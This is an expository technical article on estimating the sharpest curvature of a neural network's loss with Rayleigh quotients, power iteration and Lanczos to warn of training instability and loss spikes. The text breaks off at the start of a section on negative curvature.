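# Rayleigh quotient estimates of loss curvature as a warning of training instability

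## How sharp curvature makes training unstable

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, step by step to reduce its errors. Training becomes unstable when the steps are so large that each one overshoots by more than the last and the errors grow. The largest safe step depends on curvature, which is how fast the slope of the error changes as the parameters change, and above all on the curvature in the sharpest direction. Nobody can compute that sharpest curvature exactly for a large model, so researchers estimate it, usually with a Rayleigh quotient, a formula from linear algebra that gives the curvature along a chosen direction. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so a warning based on it may miss an instability.

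### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The loss is a number that measures the network's errors on its training data. A language model's loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. People often picture the loss as a landscape in which each setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is the height there.

The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. It points uphill, so gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves the parameters the other way:

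new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that engineers choose and often change on a schedule as training goes on.

Averaging the loss over all the training data at every step would take far too long, so each step uses a different random sample of the data, called a minibatch. A minibatch is small only relative to the full dataset. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a language model with minibatches of about 34 million tokens, out of 15.1 trillion for the whole of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The classical theory of stability concerns the full-batch loss, which is the loss averaged over all the data.

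The Hessian, written H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. H has a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. A small move along an eigenvector changes the gradient only in that direction, by the length of the move times the corresponding eigenvalue.

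The eigenvalue is therefore the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. A large one means a narrow valley with steep walls, and one near zero means almost flat ground. The largest eigenvalue of all is the sharpness, which Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, describe as the worst-case curvature of the landscape. (Other writers have used "sharpness" for other quantities, often in connection with how well a network handles new data.)

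### Where the threshold comes from

Take the simplest possible valley, a loss with one parameter x:

L(x) = ½ λ x²

The curvature is λ, the bottom of the valley is at x = 0, and so x is also the error, the distance left to go. The slope at x is λx. One step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − η λ x = (1 − ηλ) x

and after t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. The multiplier 1 − ηλ settles everything. If ηλ is below 1, the error shrinks smoothly. If ηλ lies between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so each step crosses the valley floor and lands on the opposite wall, a little lower down. If ηλ exceeds 2, each step lands higher up the opposite wall than it started. The error grows, in other words, once

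λ > 2/η

and 2/η is the stability threshold of plain gradient descent.

With a learning rate of 0.01 the threshold is 200. The table follows three valleys from a starting error of 1.

| Curvature λ | Multiplier | Error at steps 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Loss at step 0 | Loss at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.0625 | 75 | 0.29 |
| 200 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | 100 | 100 |
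| 250 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, 5.0625 | 125 | 3,204 |

At curvature 250, the error after ten steps is 58 times its starting size, and the loss is more than 3,300 times its starting value. A run can also cross the threshold without any change in curvature. Doubling the learning rate to 0.02 lowers the threshold to 100, so the valley with curvature 150, which was stable before, now has a multiplier of −2.

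A network has a great many parameters, but on a quadratic loss this changes little. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, show that if one measures the parameters along the eigenvectors, each coordinate evolves on its own, exactly as in the one-parameter valley with its own eigenvalue in place of λ. Their illustration has two eigenvalues, 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09 the threshold is about 22 and gradient descent converges. At 0.11 the threshold drops to about 18. The error along the gentle direction still shrinks, by a factor of 0.89 a step, while along the steep direction it grows by a factor of 1.2, and the run as a whole diverges. One bad direction among billions is enough, which is why the sharpness sets the limit and the average curvature does not. (A negative eigenvalue makes the multiplier larger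 than 1, so the parameters slide away at any learning rate, but they slide downhill and the loss falls.)

The loss of a real network is not quadratic. Close to the current parameters θ, however, a quadratic approximates it:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where Δ is a small move, g the gradient, and the superscript T marks a dot product. The Hessian does the work of λ. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on this local approximation. What it does on the true loss is a matter for experiment.

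Cohen and colleagues ran that experiment on a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and 5,000 training images. They used full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, so the threshold was 200, as in the table. The sharpness climbed during training until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, and the swings grew, as the quadratic predicts. At first the swings were too small to stop the loss from falling, but about 215 steps after the sharpness reached 200, the loss spiked. Contrary to the quadratic's prediction, the run did not diverge, and the loss began to fall again, though unevenly.

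The spike comes some time after the crossing because a tiny error takes time to grow. On a quadratic with curvature 250, the error grows a millionfold in about 34 steps. With curvature 202, just over the stability threshold, the same growth takes about 700 steps. A crossing can therefore come well before any visible damage, and a curvature monitor would have to give its warning in that interval.

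Larger experiments with minibatches broadly support the threshold. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers, translation models and language models at many learning rates. Training succeeded only in runs that entered the region where the sharpness is at most about 2/η, and the runs that failed were outside it shortly before they failed. The sharpness at the start of training was a poorer guide to the outcome. Some models began above the threshold, were briefly unstable and then trained normally. Others began below it but failed because the curvature rose sharply in the first steps, one of them before step 100. A useful monitor therefore has to repeat the measurement during training.

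### The Rayleigh quotient

Finding the largest eigenvalue by writing out the whole Hessian is impractical for a large network, because a network with n parameters has a Hessian with n² entries. For a billion parameters that is a quintillion entries, which Rahimi (2026) points out in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* is more than the largest data centers can store. The biggest model in *K2-Horizon* has 379 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.4 × 10²³ entries.

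What a computer can do is multiply the Hessian by one vector without ever forming the Hessian, an operation called a Hessian-vector product. That is all the Rayleigh quotient needs. For a direction v it is

R(v) = vᵀHv / vᵀv

The numerator is the dot product of v with Hv, and the denominator removes the effect of v's length. R(v) is therefore the curvature of the loss at the current parameters in the direction of v. If v is an eigenvector, R(v) is its eigenvalue. Otherwise, R(v) is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one.

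For the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, the Rayleigh quotient is 10.5 along the direction halfway between the two eigenvectors. This is well below the threshold of about 18 for a learning rate of 0.11, so the reading looks safe even though gradient descent is diverging. Iterative methods improve the estimate by turning v toward the top eigenvector, one Hessian-vector product at a time, and the reading rises toward the true sharpness from below. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer than five products per training step by starting each search from the direction the previous one found. Other methods can take hundreds, and Kalra and colleagues note that most studies of sharpness have therefore used networks of around 10 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models whose failures cost the most.

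### Loss spikes, divergence and what they cost

A loss spike is a sudden, large rise in the training loss. Many spikes pass within a few steps. If the loss does not come back down, training has diverged. In extreme cases, the numbers overflow and the loss becomes "not a number", which is how Gilmer and colleagues define divergence.

A model with two parameters, discussed in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), shows how a loss spike can end on its own. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so its minima form a long curved valley with walls that are steep at the ends and gentler in the middle. With a learning rate of 0.95, the stability threshold for curvature is 2.11. The run starts near a point where the curvature across the valley is 2.74, and within two steps the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66. The bouncing also moves the parameters along the valley toward the gentler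 part, where they settle at a curvature of 2.01, just under the threshold. This can't happen with a quadratic loss because its curvature is the same everywhere.

Engineers can't count on a large run to recover from instability by itself. They save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and when the loss becomes unstable enough, they return to a checkpoint and discard the training done since. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's earlier report on a 70-billion-parameter model, recommends letting narrow spikes in the loss pass, because every restart uses compute. It recommends automatic rollback only for wide spikes, which the team found sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. The automatic system rolled back when the loss stayed above one limit for a whole window of steps and exceeded a higher limit at some point in that window.

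*K2-Horizon* describes repeated loss spikes in unusual detail. Near step 199,555 of the first phase of pre-training, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked there. The run got past this point after going back to step 196,000, which meant repeating 3,500 steps, or about 117 billion tokens. It got stuck again around step 200,520, where it went back to a single checkpoint more than forty times and continued only after a deeper rollback to step 200,000.

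During pre-training, the team made 40 rollbacks, 35 of them after a spike. The largest discarded 4,217 steps. At 33,554,432 tokens per step, that is about 141 billion tokens, a little under 1 percent of the total budget.

Rollbacks are not a reliable fix either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, says that rollbacks restored training temporarily but the spikes recurred. DeepSeek linked the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialized sub-networks, but did not fully explain why its remedies worked. Farid lists as an open problem whether the spikes in large pre-training runs are crossings of the stability threshold.

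Curvature can give an earlier warning than the loss. The monitor in *K2-Horizon* reads the training loss every 30 minutes, so it can act only after the loss has risen. In Cohen and colleagues' small network, at least, curvature crossed the stability threshold about 200 steps before the loss rose.

That head start is useful only if the estimate reveals the rise in sharpness in time, and if we know what kind of instability the rise predicts. A Rayleigh quotient of the full-batch Hessian is never higher than the sharpness and is often lower, so the sharpness may already exceed 2/η while the estimate is still below it. The 2/η threshold also applies to plain gradient descent on a full-batch, quadratic loss. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on minibatches with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and so has a different threshold. Even when the estimate correctly shows that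 the threshold has been crossed, the result isn't necessarily the kind of spike that loses 141 billion tokens of training, since Cohen and colleagues' network crossed the threshold and went on learning.

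## What an underestimate can and cannot warn of

The Rayleigh quotient never exceeds the sharpness. The size of the error depends on the angle between the chosen direction and the sharpest one.

### Why the reading is never too high

Write the Hessian's eigenvalues in descending order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, so that λ₁ is the sharpness. Let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ be the matching eigenvectors, each of length 1. They are perpendicular to one another and there is one for every parameter, so any direction v is a combination of them:

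v = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Let v also have length 1, which changes nothing because the quotient ignores length. The squares c₁², c₂², …, cₙ² then add up to 1. Multiplying by H stretches each eigenvector by its own eigenvalue:

Hv = c₁λ₁u₁ + c₂λ₂u₂ + … + cₙλₙuₙ

In the dot product of v with Hv, every term that pairs two different eigenvectors is zero. What remains is

R(v) = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + cₙ²λₙ

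This is an average of the eigenvalues with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so R(v) ≤ λ₁. Nor can it fall below λₙ. Tropp (2021), in *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Approximating Extreme Eigenvalues*, gives the same two limits for methods that search a whole family of directions and keep the highest quotient. A cleverer search can therefore raise the reading toward the sharpness but, rounding errors aside, never past it. (The products must use the Hessian of the full-batch loss. With a minibatch, the reading can come out too high.)

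### How far below the truth it can fall

Because the weights add up to 1, subtracting R(v) from λ₁ gives

λ₁ − R(v) = c₂²(λ₁ − λ₂) + c₃²(λ₁ − λ₃) + … + cₙ²(λ₁ − λₙ)

Let a be the angle between v and the top eigenvector u₁. Then c₁² = cos²a, and the other weights add up to sin²a. Each bracket is at least λ₁ − λ₂ and at most λ₁ − λₙ, so the shortfall has a limit on both sides:

(λ₁ − λ₂) sin²a ≤ λ₁ − R(v) ≤ (λ₁ − λₙ) sin²a

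Ramasinghe and colleagues expand the shortfall in the same way, but they mistakenly give its lower limit, (λ₁ − λ₂) sin²a, as its upper limit. With eigenvalues 250, 240 and 0, a direction halfway between the first and third eigenvectors has a Rayleigh quotient of 125. The shortfall is therefore 125, but their formula gives an upper limit of 5. The mistake also affects their guarantee of accuracy after a given number of Hessian-vector products, but not the accuracy they measured in experiments.

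The lower limit matters most when the top eigenvalue is well separated from the rest, because any misalignment between v and u₁ then lowers the reading. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found such isolated eigenvalues in a language model with 160 million parameters. If several eigenvalues sit close together at the top, v can be far from u₁ and still give a good reading, as long as it lies in the span of their eigenvectors. Martinsson and Tropp (2020), in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, point out that an estimate can be nearly right even when v is not close to any top eigenvector. Such an estimate is good enough for monitoring, which uses only the eigenvalue.

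The upper limit on the underestimate depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which in a neural network can be negative. Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They call the result only indicative, because they did not know how OpenAI had trained the model or on what data. If this holds for models during training, a modest misalignment can lower the reading a lot. With a sharpness of 250, a second eigenvalue of 100 and an angle of 30 degrees from the top eigenvector, the reading is 212.5 if the smallest eigenvalue is also 100, but it can be as low as 125 if the smallest is −250.

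### When the alarm sounds

Suppose the top eigenvalue is 250, all the others are 100, and the learning rate is 0.01. The stability threshold is then 200, so the run is unstable under the quadratic approximation. Because the other eigenvalues are all equal, the upper and lower limits on the Rayleigh quotient coincide, and it is exactly 250 − 150 sin²a, where a is the angle between the test vector and the top eigenvector.

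| Angle from the top eigenvector | Reading | Alarm at 200? |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 250 | Yes |
| 15° | 240 | Yes |
| 30° | 212.5 | Yes |
| 45° | 175 | No |
| 60° | 137.5 | No |
| 90° | 100 | No |

The switch happens at about 35 degrees, where sin²a is one third. The rows all have the same curvature and differ only in the monitor's direction.

Misalignment also reduces lead time. If the angle stays at 45 degrees while the sharpness rises, the reading is halfway between 100 and the sharpness, so the alarm sounds only once the sharpness passes 300, and never sounds if the sharpness levels off at 290. At a sharpness of 300, the error along the top direction doubles with every step and grows a millionfold in 20 steps, while at 202 the same growth takes about 700 steps.

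### An alarm is proof, silence is not

The sharpness is at least as large as any estimate R(v), so if R(v) is above 2/η, the sharpness is too. If R(v) is below 2/η, the sharpness may be above or below 2/η.

An underestimate of sharpness is conservative only in the sense that it gives few false alarms, and it can still miss real dangers. Engineers are being cautious when they underestimate the strength of a bridge, but not when they underestimate the load on it, and sharpness is like the load. Treating an underestimate as cautious is worse when the reading sets the learning rate. At 45 degrees in the example, a reading of 175 implies that any learning rate up to 0.0114 is stable. The true limit is 0.008, and at 0.0114 the error grows by a factor of about 1.86 each step.

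When an underestimate of the sharpness exceeds the threshold, the true sharpness does too. The alarm can still be false as a warning of a loss spike, because on a real, non-quadratic loss, crossing the threshold does not always lead to one.

Computer scientists have studied the same asymmetry in tests of whether a matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The problem is equivalent because the sharpness exceeds 2/η exactly when the matrix (2/η)I − H has a negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix. A test has one-sided error if it never rejects a positive semidefinite matrix. The algorithms in *Testing Positive Semi-Definiteness via Random Submatrices* (2020) have one-sided error because every rejection comes with a certificate that a negative eigenvalue exists. For a curvature monitor, the certificate is the vector v, and checking it takes one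 Hessian-vector product.

*Testing Positive Semidefiniteness Using Linear Measurements* (2022) considers tests that multiply a matrix by a fixed set of vectors. It proves that, barring a degenerate case, such a test can rule out positive semidefiniteness only if the matrix has negative curvature along some combination of those vectors. Otherwise, a positive semidefinite matrix could have produced the same products. A sharpness monitor of this type that must never raise a false alarm can therefore do no better than look for a Rayleigh quotient above the threshold.

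A reading below the threshold proves little about whether the largest curvature is also below it. Suppose a monitor has multiplied the Hessian by 30 vectors in a network with a billion parameters, and let w be a unit vector perpendicular to all 30. Adding a large multiple of wwᵀ to the Hessian raises the curvature along w as much as one likes but leaves all 30 products unchanged. The monitor would therefore give the same reading for both matrices, though one of them may be far over the threshold.

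An engineer could set the alarm below the threshold to make up for the underestimate. In the example, a monitor stuck at 45 degrees reads 150 when the sharpness reaches 200, so an alarm level of 150 would catch the crossing on time. But if the monitor becomes perfectly aligned, the alarm sounds at a sharpness of 150, when the run is still stable. The right margin depends on the angle and the other eigenvalues, neither of which the monitor measures.

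### Why a random direction is useless

The simplest way to choose v is at random. No eigenvector is favored over another, so each weight cᵢ² averages 1/n, and the expected reading is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / n

The expected Rayleigh quotient in a random direction is the average eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is its trace divided by the number of parameters, n. Ramasinghe and colleagues note that the alignment of a random vector with the top eigenvector shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With a million parameters, the typical angle between them is more than 89.9 degrees. If the top eigenvalue is 250 and the other 999,999 are 100, the expected Rayleigh quotient is 100.00015.

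Most eigenvalues of a trained network are close to zero, which makes the underestimate worse. If 100 of a billion eigenvalues are 250 and the rest are zero, the Rayleigh quotient along a random direction is 0.000025 on average, one ten-millionth of the sharpness.

Trying several random directions does not help, because in so many dimensions they all give nearly the same Rayleigh quotient. An iterative search for the largest eigenvalue can also be consistently wrong if it stops too early. In *The Lanczos Algorithm Under Few Iterations*, Garza-Vargas and Kulkarni (2020) studied a standard search method that combines the results of successive matrix-vector products. Their test matrix had about 2,000 eigenvalues spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one at 1.1. They ran the method 200 times from random starts. It needed more than five steps to find the outlier with decent probability, and ten were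 enough. The output after five steps was almost the same from run to run, so repeating the measurement would not have revealed the error.

### What would certify safety

Certifying that a learning rate η is safe requires an upper bound on the sharpness that is below 2/η. The bound also has to be tight. In Cohen and colleagues' small network, the sharpness rose to this threshold by itself, and when the sharpness is that close, a bound only 10 percent too high would be above 2/η whether or not the run was safe.

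**The residual.** The cheapest check uses the vector r = Hv − R(v)v, which is zero if v is an eigenvector. In terms of the weights, its squared length is

c₁²(λ₁ − R(v))² + c₂²(λ₂ − R(v))² + … + cₙ²(λₙ − R(v))²

The squared length of r is a weighted average of the squared distances between the reading and the eigenvalues. At least one of these squared distances is no larger than the average, so the reading is no farther from the nearest eigenvalue than the length of r. The monitor already has Hv, so the check takes almost no extra computation. In the example at 45 degrees, r has length 75, so at least one eigenvalue must lie between 100 and 250.

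However, the eigenvalue need not be the top one. Suppose the monitor has aligned with the sharpest direction, which has a curvature of 190, and the curvature along a perpendicular direction then rises from 100 to 250. The monitor still reads 190 and its residual is still zero. The algorithm of Ramasinghe and colleagues has an optional check that would fail here, because it returns the previous estimate without searching further if the residual is small relative to that estimate. Their theorem that the top eigenvector moves slowly does not cover this case either. It assumes that the top two eigenvalues always stay a minimum distance apart, but one curvature can overtake another only if the two are equal at some moment.

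The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it is never below the sharpness. A handful of products with random vectors can estimate it. The norm equals the sharpness if only one eigenvalue is nonzero, but in the worst case it is too large by a factor of √n for n parameters, or about 32,000 for a billion parameters. If 100 eigenvalues are 250 and the rest are zero, the norm is 2,500, ten times the sharpness.

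Replacing the squares with higher powers tightens the bound. With twentieth powers and a twentieth root, the bound for the same spectrum is about 315. But Martinsson and Tropp report that, for the hardest matrices, the number of random samples needed to estimate such a norm grows as a power of the dimension. Estimating the twentieth-power norm for such matrices with a billion parameters takes on the order of 16 million products. They expect matrices with rapidly shrinking eigenvalues to be easier, but still advise caution. An estimated norm can also be too low, and then it is no longer a bound.

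Another approach bounds the curvature from the network's structure, without computing products with the Hessian. Ramasinghe and colleagues multiply together the most that each layer can amplify a small change, and the bound on curvature grows with the square of that product. If each of 32 layers could amplify a change by a factor of 1.5, the square would be about 190 billion. The bound is loose, and it is also incomplete because its proof covers only the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as if they responded linearly to the parameters and so leaves out the curvature of the network itself. Ramasinghe and colleagues use the bound to explain why deeper networks tend to be sharper, and acknowledge that the actual curvature may be lower.

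**The Wolkowicz-Styan bound.** This bound, from 1980, needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the eigenvalues:

λ₁ ≤ μ + σ√(n − 1)

The mean eigenvalue μ is the trace of H divided by n, and the variance σ² is the trace of H² divided by n, minus μ². The Wolkowicz-Styan bound is exact if all the eigenvalues below the top one are equal. In the example with one eigenvalue of 250 and the rest 100, it gives 250, while the Frobenius norm for a network with a million parameters is about 100,000. But with 100 eigenvalues of 250 among a billion and the rest zero, the bound and the Frobenius norm are both about 2,500.

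Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, derived formulas for the two traces that let one compute the bound directly from the parameters and the training data. They tested it on a network with 13 parameters and 50 training examples. From 500 random starts they obtained 353 distinct critical points, where the gradient is essentially zero, and the bound was close to the true sharpness at these points. This is weak evidence that it would be close for large models. The factor √(n − 1) is about 3.5 for 13 parameters and about 32,000 for a billion, so the bound can be much looser for a large model. The formulas also apply only to three-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes, and the one for the trace of H² sums a term for every pair of training examples, which comes to a trillion terms for a million examples.

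A search that starts in a random direction is unlikely to miss the top eigenvector entirely, so its lower bound can be turned into an upper bound that holds with a stated probability. *A Newton-CG Algorithm with Complexity Guarantees for Smooth Unconstrained Optimization* (2018) has a simple version, which takes the highest and lowest readings of the search and doubles whichever is larger in absolute value. With high probability, the result is between one and two times the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. If the threshold is 200, this bound can show that a run is safe only when both readings are at most 100 in absolute value, so a run near the threshold would never pass.

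Tropp's theorem allows a tighter bound at a higher price. It covers searches that start from a random v and find the highest Rayleigh quotient among all combinations of v, Hv, H²v and so on, up to q multiplications by H. It measures the shortfall as a fraction of the spread, λ₁ − λₙ. With a single starting vector, it implies that

probability that the shortfall exceeds a fraction ε of the spread ≤ 4√n × e^(−(2q + 1)√ε)

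The same search also gives a lowest reading, and the same limit applies to it. For a billion parameters and a fraction of 10 percent, q = 27 is enough to make both readings that accurate with a probability above 99 percent. This takes 28 Hessian-vector products, since the last vector also needs one. The number of products grows little with model size, and would be 33 for the 379 billion parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model. Cutting the fraction to 1 percent has a larger effect, raising the number for a billion parameters to 86.

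Suppose the highest reading is 170 and the lowest is −30, a measured spread of 200. If each reading is off by at most a tenth of the true spread, the true spread is at most 250 and the sharpness at most 195. With a threshold of 200, the run is safe on the quadratic approximation. But if the lowest reading is −170, the upper bound on the sharpness rises to 212.5, which is too high to certify the run as safe, even though the highest reading has not changed. Large negative eigenvalues like those Granziol and Juarev found therefore make safety harder to certify.

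Granziol and Juarev find that each Hessian-vector product takes slightly longer than two gradient computations on the same data. At 28 products, a certificate takes about as long as 56 gradient computations, so a run that issued one at every step would take more than fifty times as long. Issuing one every 1,000 steps would add only about 6 percent to the running time, but sharpness can rise a lot between certificates, and one of Gilmer and colleagues' runs failed before step 100. The searches of Ramasinghe and colleagues need less computation, but they start from the previous direction instead of a random one, so Tropp's guarantee does not apply and they give only a lower bound.

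## Computing the estimate with Hessian-vector products

Software can compute the Hessian-vector product Hv from gradients, which every training run already calculates. A monitor that has the compute for more of these products can estimate the sharpness more closely.

### The product as a derivative

The dot product of the gradient g with a fixed vector v is a single number, gᵀv, the slope of the loss in the direction v. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami et al., 2019) shows that the derivative of this number with respect to the parameters is Hv. This holds because v is constant and the derivative of the gradient is the Hessian, H.

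For example, the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1 has loss 10x² + ½y² and gradient (20x, y). The dot product of the gradient with v = (a, b) is 20ax + by. Differentiating that with respect to x and y gives (20a, b), which is the Hessian times v, computed without writing down the matrix.

For a neural network the steps are:

1. Run the network forward and compute the loss.
2. Run a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer to get the gradient, and keep a record of every operation.
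3. Take the dot product of the gradient with v.
4. Run a second backward pass through the recorded operations. The output is Hv.
5. Divide vᵀHv by vᵀv to get the Rayleigh quotient.

Yao and colleagues count a Hessian-vector product as one backward pass, which is right if the gradient has already been computed. Ramasinghe and colleagues count roughly two. Measured times are longer. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed the product for an image network and two transformers on a single graphics processor (GPU). With the software library JAX, the product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, perhaps because the PyTorch functions were still new and the compiler did not work with some of them. The benchmark's overall estimate is that the product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times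 as much memory. The extra memory holds the record from step 2, and on a large model it can be harder to provide than the extra time.

### The product from two gradients

There is a way to avoid the second backward pass. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters θ move along v, so one can move them a little each way and compare:

Hv ≈ (gradient at θ + εv − gradient at θ − εv) / 2ε

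Here v has length 1 and ε is a small step. Granziol and Juarev use this finite-difference formula for their largest models. Their program adds εv to the parameters, computes a gradient, subtracts 2εv, computes another gradient, and adds εv to return to the start. (Because of rounding, the parameters may not return exactly to their old values, so a monitor on a live run should restore them from a copy.)

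The step size ε must balance two errors. Changes in the Hessian along the step cause an error that grows as ε², while rounding error in the difference between two nearly equal gradients grows as 1/ε. The best step is proportional to the cube root of the machine precision. For 32-bit numbers, Granziol and Juarev put it at 0.001 to 0.01, with a typical error of about 10⁻⁵. For bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in language-model training, the best step is about 0.1 and the error about 10⁻².

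Their estimate accounts for rounding error in the gradients, but rounding error in the parameters can be worse. If v is spread evenly over a billion parameters, a step of length 0.1 along v changes each one by about 0.000003. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so a parameter of that size stored in this format would not change.

A finite-difference estimate can also exceed the sharpness at θ, which an exact Rayleigh quotient never does. The formula averages Hv over the segment from θ − εv to θ + εv, and the curvature may be higher elsewhere on the segment than at θ. Suppose the curvature along v is 195 at θ and 195 + 3,000t² at distance t from θ. A step of ε = 0.1 gives an estimate of 205, which is a false alarm if the threshold is 200. A step of 0.005 gives 195.03.

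### Power iteration

The simplest search is power iteration:

1. Choose a starting vector v of length 1, usually at random.
2. Compute w = Hv.
3. Record the reading vᵀw, which is the Rayleigh quotient of v.
4. Divide w by its length and make it the new v.
5. Return to step 2 until the reading settles or the budget runs out.

Repeated multiplication by the Hessian works because each product multiplies v's component along every eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the others. On the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, a starting vector halfway between the eigenvectors gives a Rayleigh quotient of 10.5. After one multiplication, the vector is (20, 1) scaled to length 1, and the quotient is 19.95.

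The estimate takes more multiplications for large models because a random starting vector has a very small component along the top eigenvector. For example, if a model has a billion parameters, a top eigenvalue of 250 and all other eigenvalues at 100, that component starts at about 1/32,000 of the vector's length. Each multiplication by the Hessian then increases it by a factor of 2.5 relative to the rest.

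| Multiplications before the reading | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 112.5 |
| 12 | 217 |
| 15 | 249.8 |

The estimate in this example barely changes for most of the search and then jumps, so it is risky to stop when it seems to have settled. *Cockpit* (2021), a debugging tool for neural-network training, allows up to 100 iterations but stops sooner if the iterate converges to within a relative tolerance of 0.001. A similar rule applied to the estimate here would end the search after two products, with an estimate of 100. Real spectra are more spread out, so the estimate seldom stays this flat, but a flat estimate still doesn't prove that the search has found the top eigenvalue.

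If the second eigenvalue is close to the first, v converges to the top eigenvector very slowly, but the Rayleigh quotient can be an accurate estimate of the top eigenvalue long before v converges.

### Lanczos

Power iteration throws away every vector except the latest. The Lanczos method uses the same products but searches all combinations of the vectors it has produced:

1. Choose a starting vector q₁ of length 1.
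2. At step i, compute w = Hqᵢ.
3. Record αᵢ = qᵢᵀw, the Rayleigh quotient of qᵢ.
4. Subtract αᵢqᵢ from w, and from the second step on also subtract βᵢ₋₁qᵢ₋₁. What remains is perpendicular to all the earlier vectors.
5. Record its length as βᵢ, and divide by that length to get qᵢ₊₁.
6. After m products, build a small m-by-m matrix with the α's on the diagonal and the β's just above and below it. Its largest eigenvalue is the highest Rayleigh quotient among all combinations of q₁ to qₘ.

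For the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, again starting from a vector halfway between the two eigenvectors, α₁ is 10.5, β₁ is 9.5 and α₂ is 10.5. The matrix with rows (10.5, 9.5) and (9.5, 10.5) has eigenvalues 20 and 1, so two Hessian-vector products give the largest eigenvalue exactly.

Granziol and Juarev measured an overhead of less than 2 percent for the arithmetic beyond the products themselves. Memory is a bigger problem. In exact arithmetic, each new vector is automatically perpendicular to all the old ones, but rounding errors break this, and the method starts to find the same eigenvalue again. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several of these "ghost" eigenvalues within 25 iterations on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Storing all the vectors and keeping each new one perpendicular to them prevents ghosts. For a billion parameters in 32-bit numbers, each vector takes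 4 gigabytes, so 28 vectors take 112 gigabytes. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with 379 billion parameters, they would take about 42 terabytes. Granziol instead keeps large runs short, often at 10 iterations. Ghosts are tolerable in a sharpness monitor because a second copy of the top eigenvalue wastes products but does not raise the reading. However, ten products may be too few to find the top eigenvalue.

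### Guarantees for a random start

Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved in 1992 how many products a random start needs in the worst case. Their result for power iteration, as Martinsson and Tropp restate it, is that after q multiplications

expected shortfall, as a fraction of λ₁ ≤ 0.871 × ln n / (q − 1)

where n is the number of parameters. The bound needs no gap between the top two eigenvalues. For a billion parameters, an expected shortfall of at most 10 percent takes about 180 products.

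Lanczos does much better because its error falls with the square of the number of products. *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (Urschel, 2020) quotes the 1992 bound on its expected error. That bound requires 37 products for the same accuracy and size. Tropp's theorem, which limits the probability of a large shortfall rather than the average shortfall, requires only 28.

Power iteration and Lanczos both converge faster when there is a clear gap between the two largest eigenvalues, but Lanczos speeds up more. If the second eigenvalue is 1 percent below the first, the error bounds in Martinsson and Tropp's survey shrink with each Hessian-vector product by about 1 percent for power iteration and about 18 percent for Lanczos.

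The power-iteration guarantee assumes that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, which is rarely true for a neural network. Urschel notes that the 1992 Lanczos bound applies to any Hessian if the shortfall is measured against the spread λ₁ − λₙ. Both bounds describe the worst case, and the estimates converge faster for many spectra. However, Martinsson and Tropp cite a proof that any method limited to products with the matrix can need on the order of log n of them to produce a meaningful estimate. For a network with a billion parameters, the natural logarithm of n is about 21. A monitor that computes only five products at each training step therefore can't rely on starting from a new random vector each time.

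### When negative curvature captures the search

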